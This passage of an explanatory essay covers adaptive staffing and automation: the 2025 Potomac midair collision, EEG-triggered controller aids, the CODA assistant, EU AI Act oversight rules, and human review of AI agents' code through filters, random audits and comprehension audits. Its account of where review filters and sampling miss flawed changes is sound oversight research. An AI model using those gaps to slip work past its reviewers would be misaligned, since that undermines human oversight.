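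Splitting a sector means the two controllers have to coordinate with each other, so it doesn't halve the work. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how controllers coordinate with neighbouring sectors, pass on authorisations and make sure that both sides understand the conditions for transferring an aircraft. A controller who opens a position also needs a briefing from the one who is already busy.

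Controllers at the Washington tower disagreed about whether to split the local and helicopter positions. One preferred to combine them when few helicopters were flying, because this avoided the "back and forth" and helped him build a bigger picture of the traffic. Another valued the extra pair of eyes and the quieter radio, and said that separate positions made a sudden influx of helicopters easier to manage. A third thought that combining the positions could reduce situation awareness by dividing a controller's attention. They may all be right, since splitting the work justifies the extra coordination only when there is a lot of work to share.

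### One controller and twelve aircraft

On 29 January 2025, at about 8:48 p.m., a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on board both aircraft died. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), one controller was working both the local and helicopter positions.

The tower had run the two positions as one since 3:40 that afternoon. Under its written procedures, they should normally have been separate until 9:30 on weekday evenings, but the supervisor could combine them after considering traffic, weather, staffing and other factors. They had been separate for only about an hour and 20 minutes all day. The investigators couldn't determine why the positions were combined, and seven months earlier the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to record a reason.

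The table shows how many aircraft the controller was handling.

| Time before the collision | All aircraft | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| About 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| About 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| About 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. He thought about asking for someone to take the helicopters, but then one left the area and the work became manageable. He said he would have asked if two more had arrived. When the traffic rose again, he had much less time to ask. His radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes, and he spent 60% of the last two minutes talking or listening to aircraft.

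Three certified controllers and one still training at the tower were on a break outside the control room and could have helped. In her testimony to Congress as NTSB chairwoman, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) explains that the tower was below its target staffing level but had enough people on duty that night, and that a shortage was not the reason for combining the positions. The investigators concluded that the supervisor should have separated the positions, given the amount and complexity of the traffic, and that leaving them combined had harmed the controller's performance and situation awareness.

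### What another controller might have changed

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew said they could see it and asked to keep clear of it by eye (visual separation), and he agreed. But poor radio reception had cut out the word "circling", so the crew didn't hear that the jet would turn towards a different runway. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a radio switch as he spoke, which blocked the words "pass behind that".

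At the busiest point, separate positions would have left one controller with seven aeroplanes and the other with five helicopters. The helicopter controller could have noticed the conflict earlier. The investigators concluded that the crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory", but not that another controller would have prevented the collision.

That caution seems right. The crew would still have heard a better warning over the same poor radio, and they believed they had already found the jet. If the work had been split, different controllers would also have handled the two aircraft. The helicopter controller's main job is to keep helicopters away from arriving aeroplanes, so that person would probably have been looking for this conflict, but would have needed the local controller to instruct the jet.

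The investigators were more definite about what the existing controller could have done. If he had given either crew a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as climb or turn, that crew could have acted at once to avoid the collision. Instead, he asked the helicopter crew a question. Homendy said this took less thought than composing an alert, and that the controller had little time or capacity left. A colleague might therefore have helped most by freeing him to respond properly to a danger he had already seen.

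The controller had an assistant whose duties included alerting him to conflicts. Because the positions were combined, she also had to monitor both the helicopter and aeroplane frequencies. In the last minutes she was writing down what the helicopters were doing, which the investigators thought should have waited. More staff at the desk would have helped only if they had spent those minutes watching the aircraft.

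### The supervisor as a trigger

Adaptive staffing, like adaptive automation, needs a trigger. In this tower the trigger was the supervisor's judgement, and it failed. He said afterwards that the tower had been working only one helicopter at a time in the hour before the accident, but the controller had between three and five at every point in the table. On a scale of 1 to 5, the supervisor rated the traffic's complexity 2, the controller rated it 3 or 4, and the assistant rated it 4.

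He had worked various positions for more than four hours, including over two hours in his current spell as supervisor. The investigators concluded that long hours on position and complacency had probably made him less alert. They cite a simulation by Thackray and Touchstone in which controllers took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same height, after more than 90 minutes on the task. Under their labour agreement, controllers shouldn't work for more than two hours without a break, but the agreement doesn't cover supervisors.

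A supervisor who mostly listens and looks out of the window can be underloaded while the controller beside him is overloaded, so his own experience of the shift is a poor guide to how the controller is coping. The controller could ask for help, but operators do not reliably ask when they need it.

The NTSB recommended that supervisors have limits on how long they may work without relief, and that they record their reasons when they combine another position with local control. It also recommended a tool to help them assess risk as conditions change. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, says such a tool would have helped this supervisor.

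### The route, the schedule and the cockpit

Staffing was one of several causes, and the investigators listed others first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had placed a helicopter route very close to the landing path for one of the runways. It didn't review the route regularly or act on recommendations and data that pointed to the danger. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation. The helicopter crew failed to keep clear of the jet. They were also flying above the route's maximum height because the Army hadn't made sure its pilots understood how their altimeters could be wrong.

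The tower's workload depended partly on how many flights it accepted. In 2023 the facility that guides aircraft towards the airport asked to cut the arrival rate from 36 an hour to 32 for the runway and weather conditions that applied on the night of the collision. A manager at the tower recalled that district managers called the request "too political". The FAA reduced the rate to 30 an hour three weeks after the collision. Accepting fewer arrivals reduces everyone's work without a handover, much as slowing down would have done on the McCain.

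The report's strongest claim for automation is that a newer cockpit collision-avoidance system, modified to give instructions at lower heights than the present one, reduced the risk of a collision by more than 90% in simulations of the accident. Like NuScale's monitoring, the system is fixed automation, so it needs no trigger.

### Switching aids on with brain signals

Controllers can also get automated help at their own desks. Hilburn and colleagues used a critical event to trigger this help. A critical-event rule set at ten aircraft would have turned the help on 13 minutes before the Washington collision, but would have done so whether or not the controller was coping.

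In theory, a measure of the controller's own state avoids that problem. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested one on 12 student controllers finishing their three-year training in Toulouse. The students wore electrode caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). As a task gets harder, slow theta waves tend to strengthen at the front of the head, and faster alpha waves tend to weaken further back.

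The system worked in four steps:

1. Each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The software learned which features of that person's brain signals best told the two apart, and set a threshold between them.
2. During the test, it combined those features into a workload score, using overlapping two-second pieces of the recording.
3. It averaged the score over the last 30 seconds, so that the aids wouldn't keep switching on and off.
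4. When the average rose above the threshold, it switched the aids on, and when the average fell below, it switched them off.

The four aids left every decision to the controller. One suppressed non-critical alerts. Another highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio. A third put a shrinking box around aircraft in danger of colliding, to draw the eye faster than a blinking colour does. The fourth hid aircraft that didn't affect the controller's sector.

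Each student worked through two realistic 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive aids and one without. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The aids came on significantly more often in the hard part. The brain index rose from the easy part to the hard part without the aids but did not rise significantly with them, and in the hard part it was lower with the aids than without. The students also operated the interface faster with the aids, for example when passing an aircraft to the next sector. They reported somewhat less workload, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.068).

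These results are encouraging for a small trial, and they fit the idea that automation can relieve an operator without taking over the judgement. They are weaker evidence that the brain index is a good trigger, because the experiment had no condition in which the aids stayed on throughout, or came on when the number of aircraft passed a limit. Since the traffic became hard on a schedule, a clock could have switched the aids on at the right time. The brain index might do better when two controllers react differently to the same traffic, but the experiment didn't test that.

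On the calibration data, the index also told easy from hard traffic correctly only about 75% of the time, where guessing would have managed about half. It was both the trigger and one of the main measures of success. An emptier screen might change a person's alpha waves without making their job easier, so the faster reactions are better evidence of a benefit than the lower index. But using a menu faster doesn't establish that there would be fewer conflicts between aircraft.

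The Washington controller already had a simple aid of this type. A conflict alert was sounding in the tower at least 20 seconds before the collision, and he queried the helicopter less than two seconds after the alert becomes audible on the recording. A more eye-catching alert would probably have helped him little, because his error was in how he responded.

### CODA's three inputs

CODA, short for COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant, was a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026. It combined brain and body signals with information about the traffic, for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Veyrié and colleagues describe its rules for deciding when to help. The assistant uses three inputs:

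- Traffic: how many aircraft there are and how complicated their paths are.
- Task load: how many routine jobs are waiting, such as coordination with the next sector.
- Mental state: an estimate of the controller's workload, stress, fatigue and alertness, from physiological and behavioural signals.

The system scores each input as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for the present and for the near future. It takes a weighted average of the two scores, and then uses the highest of the three averages. Suppose traffic is medium now but the forecast is high. With equal weights it scores 2.5. If task load averages 2 and mental state 1.5, the overall score is 2.5. The assistant then compares this with thresholds that separate three modes:

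- Manual: the controller does everything, and the assistant monitors and informs.
- Proactive-Light: the assistant offers to take certain tasks, and the controller must approve.
- Proactive-Strong: the assistant takes tasks and announces it, and the controller has a short time to veto this or can take them back.

The score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, and the threshold for reducing help is lower than the one for increasing it. Both rules limit the switching that harmed performance in the Navy experiments. If the system has no reliable reading of the controller's mental state, it can't go beyond Proactive-Light.

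CODA also restricts which tasks the assistant may take on. It can handle a routine change of transponder code, which identifies an aircraft on radar, or suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. Any flight in a detected or suspected conflict stays with the controller, so CODA can't help directly with the decision that most needs attention. This limit is stricter than the one in the Dutch naval design, where the machine could take over the hardest contact because nobody had dealt with it.

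Because the formula uses the highest of the three scores, taken literally it would give more automation to a drowsy controller with hardly any traffic, whose mental state alone scores high. More automation is the wrong remedy for underload. Veyrié and colleagues say elsewhere that a poor mental state should count in favor of more automation when traffic or task load is also high. If the software enforces that condition, the drowsy controller would get no extra automation but would still need a break or a replacement.

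### Four controllers in Madrid

The 2026 paper describes the design but doesn't measure its effects. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) summarises the results of CODA's final test, held in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers worked in a realistic simulation, with people playing the pilots over the radio. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell steadily in another, and peaked sharply twice in the third. For technical reasons, the prototype could adapt in only one way, by assigning whole flights to the AI or returning them to the controller.

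The controllers had less stress and fatigue and better situation awareness, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Their mental workload didn't change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to having to monitor the flights the AI was managing. So the assistant added checking while removing some other work, as earlier computer aids had done. A notice from CODA about its final report nevertheless lists workload among the improvements.

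Four people are too few to establish how much any of this would help in practice. The system predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well, but stress and alertness less accurately. It would be risky to use such forecasts to decide when a controller is fit to take work back, although they may be good enough to prompt someone to check.

### Automation that calls for a colleague

*COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the CODA project, describes an assistant that, besides moving flights, might raise the level of automation, switch on other AI tools, or "request changes to the airspace (sector splitting)". With the last option, automation would time a staffing change. The Madrid prototype didn't include that option, so it remains an untested aim.

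The aim is promising because the Washington tower had enough people but no reliable signal for when to call them. Software that counted aircraft and radio calls could have shown the supervisor that his impression of one helicopter at a time was wrong. It wouldn't have needed brain signals, and a false alarm would have cut short a rested controller's break. A supervisor could still ignore the alerts, and would probably start to if they came every evening.

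Such a system could also respond better to underload than an assistant that only takes work away. If it detected a tired controller in quiet traffic, it could suggest relieving that controller or combining two positions so that the remaining controller had enough to do. The supervisor could check the suggestion before anyone moved, which matters when the system can't determine why a controller has stopped responding.

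### Half a minute or several

An aid at the controller's desk can start helping much sooner than a colleague can. The index in the Toulouse experiment averages the last 30 seconds, so it should fully reflect a sudden rise in workload within about that time, and the aids then come on immediately. CODA's forecasts could bring help before workload rises, but its minimum waiting times would delay the response to an unexpected rise.

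Adding a second controller takes longer. Somebody must notice the need and call the person back from a break. The second controller then needs a briefing on where each aircraft is and what instructions the first controller has given it. The time depends on the tower and the traffic, but three minutes would be quick for someone who starts outside the control room.

On that assumption, a call made when the Washington controller reached 12 aircraft would have come too late. A call three and a half minutes before the collision, when he had ten, would have forced him to brief a colleague when he could least spare the attention, a danger also seen on the McCain. A call 13 minutes before, when he also had ten and was starting to feel overwhelmed, would have left time for the briefing and for both controllers to settle in.

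A fast aid could help a controller until a colleague arrives, if the wait is short and the aid suits the problem. In Washington, the Toulouse aids could have run for about the last minute, clearing the screen and highlighting callers, but someone would still have had to tell one of the aircraft to turn.

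## Overseeing AI systems: a two-person rule and the review of AI agents' work

A control tower supervisor decides from hour to hour how many people should share the work. For one kind of AI system, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a minimum in advance by requiring at least two people to check certain results before anyone acts on them. No such rule covers the code that AI agents now write for software companies, and the amount of that code is growing much faster than the number of people available to read it.

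### One staffing rule among the design duties

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and mostly concerns their design. The provider, usually the developer, must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and interrupt it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties mostly serve two of the four conditions of effective oversight: knowing enough about the situation and having the power to change it.

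In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar for researchers in law, psychology and computer science. In the report's legal overview, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act gives few technical details. The provider has to work out suitable measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The staffing rule applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database of photographs. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

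The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A second check takes time, which may matter when police are looking for someone dangerous. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of asylum, so the exception may remove the second person where a mistake does the most harm.

Article 26 requires deployers of any high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

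These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Is "separately" enough?

The Act doesn't define "separately". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two ways to divide a check between two people in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The second person may review the first person's decision, or both may decide at the same time without knowing what the other thinks. The EDPS says the second arrangement reduces the influence of the first judgement, but offers this as practical advice and not as an interpretation of the law.

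On a loose reading, both arrangements count as separate. The Act's preamble suggests it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications. But a log of two people pressing "confirm" a minute apart can't show whether the second knew the first one's answer, or whether either studied the face.

Both verifiers know the system's answer, even if neither knows the other's. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Two verifiers comparing the same blurred camera image with the same suggested photograph could likewise make the same mistake independently.

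The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, operators record their own judgement before they see the system's. A person can't search a large database of faces unaided, but they could choose from several similar photographs without knowing which one the system had picked. The two checks would then be more independent of both the machine and each other. They would also take longer, and people could still check less because they know that a partner is checking too.

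The rule still helps when the two people's judgments aren't fully independent, because both must confirm a match and either can block it. But it also blocks more correct matches than a single verifier would. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, two independent verifiers will block nearly 10% of them (1 − 0.95²). That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the alternative is to detain the wrong person.

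### The time to look

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases one person may handle, though the duty to support overseers could include giving them enough time. Requiring a second check could leave operators with less time for each match. Suppose four operators verify 400 matches a day between them, or 100 each. If every match needs two people and the deployer hires no one, each operator has 200 to verify and half as much time for each. The deployer would get two confirmations of every match, but both could be superficial.

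The EDPS treats time as a condition of real oversight and gives an example of what can happen without it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result but could seldom use it, because they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

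Langer and colleagues list workload, training and motivation among the human factors that affect oversight, and time and resources among the conditions an organisation must provide. They expect oversight to involve teams, with different people responsible for different layers. They also name adaptive automation and the design of handovers as ways to support overseers. The seminar didn't test any of these ideas or compare a larger team with better automation.

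One of its working groups did consider a case where both remedies matter. A remote operator with other work to do oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which call for help in critical situations. The calls interrupt that work, and several may arrive at once. The group thought each call should include the vehicle's location, the reason for the call and some possible responses. This would shorten the handover but not eliminate it. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of automated driving which found that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take control. The vehicle itself must make any decision needed sooner.

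The group also asked whether such a vehicle can always reach a safe state, such as stopping at the roadside, without help. Software under review usually has such a state, because an unapproved change can wait.

### Doubling output at a software company

The Act's oversight duties don't normally cover the code that AI agents write inside a company, so software makers set their own rules, which vary widely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) mentions guidelines from the software project Debian that require a person to review every change. The company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code.

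Most companies are somewhere in between. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

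The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Not all of this was necessarily due to AI. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues put the gain associated with AI at about 1.46 times. But the reviewers' workload depended on all pull requests, whatever the cause of the increase. The company had also gained developers, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

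| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Human effort was steadier than it appears from the percentages. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. By a rough calculation, reviewers commented on 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, a 1.7-fold increase that only slightly exceeded the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People's capacity for careful review apparently hardly changed, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or not reviewed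 by a person at all. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 of the first 100 to about 99 of the later 310.

The quality measures didn't get clearly worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The company accepted 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which He and colleagues consider a small drift.

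This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and perhaps evidence that much of the lost human review hadn't been catching serious bugs. But the measures don't cover service failures or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues also warn that an acceptance rate means less once the reviewers become more lenient. The company didn't limit its developers' AI use and had many new code projects, where the gains were largest. Other companies may therefore see a smaller rise in output and less strain on reviewers.

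### More agents than reviewers

To restore the earlier load per reviewer, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had in April 2026. But its reviewers were mostly developers, who were also using AI to write more code, so each new hire would have produced more code to review as well as helping to review it.

The numbers are much larger at the companies that build the AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If one person could properly follow ten of them, which seems optimistic, the platform would need 3,000 people watching at any moment, and 6,000 if the number of agents doubled.

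Nobody seems to be planning for that. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describing the stage of automation he says the company is approaching: "Hundreds to thousands of agents run; you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Monitoring by exception means people look only when something seems wrong. The number of people needed then depends on the number of exceptions, and a person or a system has to decide what counts as one.

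### Tired reviewers

Newman and colleagues studied the strain on reviewers at a large software company by interviewing 24 developers and then surveying 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those they asked to compare reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it drained them more and 24% disagreed, while 53% said they had less patience and focus for it and 19% disagreed. In addition, 47% said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often.

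These are the developers' own reports, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. People who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Still, the answers fit what He and colleagues found in another company's records, where the share of reviews with comments shrank. They differ from those of the Dutch naval officers, who fell behind without rating their workload any higher. Reviewers can see the queue of unread changes, which may make it harder for them to miss that they are behind.

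Part of the burden comes from how people now write code. Developers reported that they more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes. One interviewee said that people push out what the agent produced and expect others to check it. This resembles social loafing, since author and reviewer may each rely on the other to have read the code.

AI reviewers haven't solved the problem. Most developers who used AI for reviewing said it made their reviews better and faster, but they found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't use it. The most likely explanation is that overloaded people turn to AI for help. More than half also said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, so someone still had to look for those issues.

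The survey asked which measures helped most, apart from AI tools. The table shows five of the fourteen.

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among their two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Changes must be finished before review | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
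| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |

The last two look equally popular, but far fewer developers had experience of blocking large changes. Among those who had, about six in ten put it in their top two, compared with about a third for more people or hours. The survey collected opinions rather than measuring effects, and it didn't separate extra people from extra time. The answers suggest that reviewers would often rather receive less work, or better-prepared work, than share the same amount with more colleagues.

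### Letting reviewers set the pace

An adaptive system could respond to overload by changing how much work reaches people. Automated checks would approve routine changes, people would review the risky ones, and the agents would submit less when the reviewers fell behind.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a day and the reviewers can read 200 of them carefully. Automated tests and an AI reviewer check every change, and a filter sends people the 200 riskiest changes, such as those that affect payments or passwords. One day, 300 changes are risky. The reviewers would either hurry or let the queue grow if it had no limit. If the queue is limited, the agents stop submitting risky work once it is full, and 100 changes wait.

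Chu and Rouse's system also responded to a backlog, but it did so by making decisions for the operator. Here the system slows down instead, much as an airport can accept fewer arrivals or a nuclear crew can shut down a confusing module. Nobody has to take over an unfamiliar task in the middle of a problem, and the reviewers still make the judgements.

A review queue works only for output that can wait. An agent that sends messages or changes a live system as it works may do harm before anyone reviews what it did. Such an agent would have to pause for review before each risky action, which reduces the benefit of using it.

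Queue length can also be a misleading trigger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, waiting times rose through 2025, and at the peak the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours. Overall waiting times then fell in 2026 because more work bypassed human review. Pull requests that received a written human comment were still slower than before the rise. A trigger based on waiting time would have let the agents speed up again even though the reviewers had not caught up.

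A better trigger would also depend on how carefully people review, measured for example by how often they comment or how many known errors they find. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output. Comments are easy to count, but a target for them could fill the record with trivial remarks, whereas finding known errors is harder to fake.

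Slowing down also conflicts with how companies often judge success. The company in the study counted completed pull requests, and one developer Newman and colleagues interviewed described having to complete three a week. A manager with a target like that has a reason to raise the limit whenever the queue fills up. Someone who isn't responsible for output would probably have to control the limit.

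### The filter decides what people see

If a filter wrongly classes a dangerous change as routine, the change never reaches the reviewers, and they will miss it however carefully they work. Selective review therefore shares a weakness with adaptive automation that takes work away from people, who can judge only the cases the machine selects for them.

Reviewers were selective before AI, and 57% of those in Newman and colleagues' survey said they had become more selective about what they examined within a change. 36% assessed a change's risk to decide how closely to look. Some have begun to hand this choice to AI. A quarter of the developers asked about their use of AI for review used it to pick out parts of a change that deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose which changes to read first.

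AI-written code also makes risk harder to judge. Reviewers used to rely partly on the author's record and read a careful colleague's work less closely. One interviewee said that every change now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or checked. Others described changes that looked sound and passed their tests but did damage elsewhere. In one case, an AI-written fix solved the reported problem but broke email viewing for nearly everyone, and the team noticed only after accepting it. A filter that looked for passing tests and a narrow purpose would probably have classed that fix as routine. If the same AI model writes the code and rates its risk, it may miss the same problem in both tasks.

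This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that people should try to read everything. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily changes have a serious flaw. If reviewers skim all 1,000 and notice 30% of the flaws, they catch three. If a filter sends them 200 changes that include eight of the flawed ones, and careful reading reveals 75% of those, they catch six. The numbers are invented, but they show how reviewers can catch more flaws with an imperfect filter than by exhausting themselves reading everything. However, nobody would know about the two flawed changes that the filter let through, so the company couldn't tell whether it had missed two or five.

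### Random audits

The usual response is to have people check a random sample of what the filter approved. In the same example, the filter approves 800 changes a day without human review. If auditors read 40 of them, they have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of that day's two flawed changes. Over 20 working days, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 87%, if they recognise every flaw they see. An audit is therefore a poor way to stop a particular bad change but a fairly good way to find out that the filter is letting some through. The company can then make the filter stricter and slow the agents so that reviewers can keep up.

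The EDPS has similar reservations about sampling, because reviewers see a decision only after it has taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no protection. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. That makes good use of the auditors' time, but if the same filter estimates the risk, the audit will miss the same cases the filter does. Some of the sample should therefore be random.

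Auditors who read 40 changes a day and find a real flaw about once in two weeks may stop looking properly, like Bainbridge's bored monitor. The EDPS describes a remedy from airport security called Threat Image Projection. The software occasionally and unpredictably adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray image, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. A company could plant known errors among code changes in the same way, provided it reliably removed them afterwards. This would keep auditors alert and give them the individual feedback that made paired monitors check properly in Cymek's experiments. It would also provide the measure of careful review that the queue lacks.

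Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people's understanding instead of the code. An independent auditor picks an important piece of AI research or development and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behaviour, but not why AI models work as they do, which nobody fully knows. No one person has to understand everything, as long as somebody on the team understands each important part. If the team fails, it must halt development of that piece, and any release that depends on it, until it has corrected the failure. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

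The proposal addresses a danger that a search for faulty code would miss. A team can approve a long series of sound changes, end up with a system that none of its members understands, and be badly prepared when something breaks. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at debugging. A failed audit also slows output when it should, by stopping work that people no longer understand, even if the queue is empty.

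Nobody has yet published a trial of comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to pay more attention if they know they may be audited, and cite evidence from Mosier and colleagues that people who feel accountable check automation more. But in what appears to be the same experiment, telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. An audit that can halt a team's work is a stronger incentive than an instruction in a simulator, so it may still have an effect. It also gives the team a reason to press for easy questions, so the auditor has to be independent.
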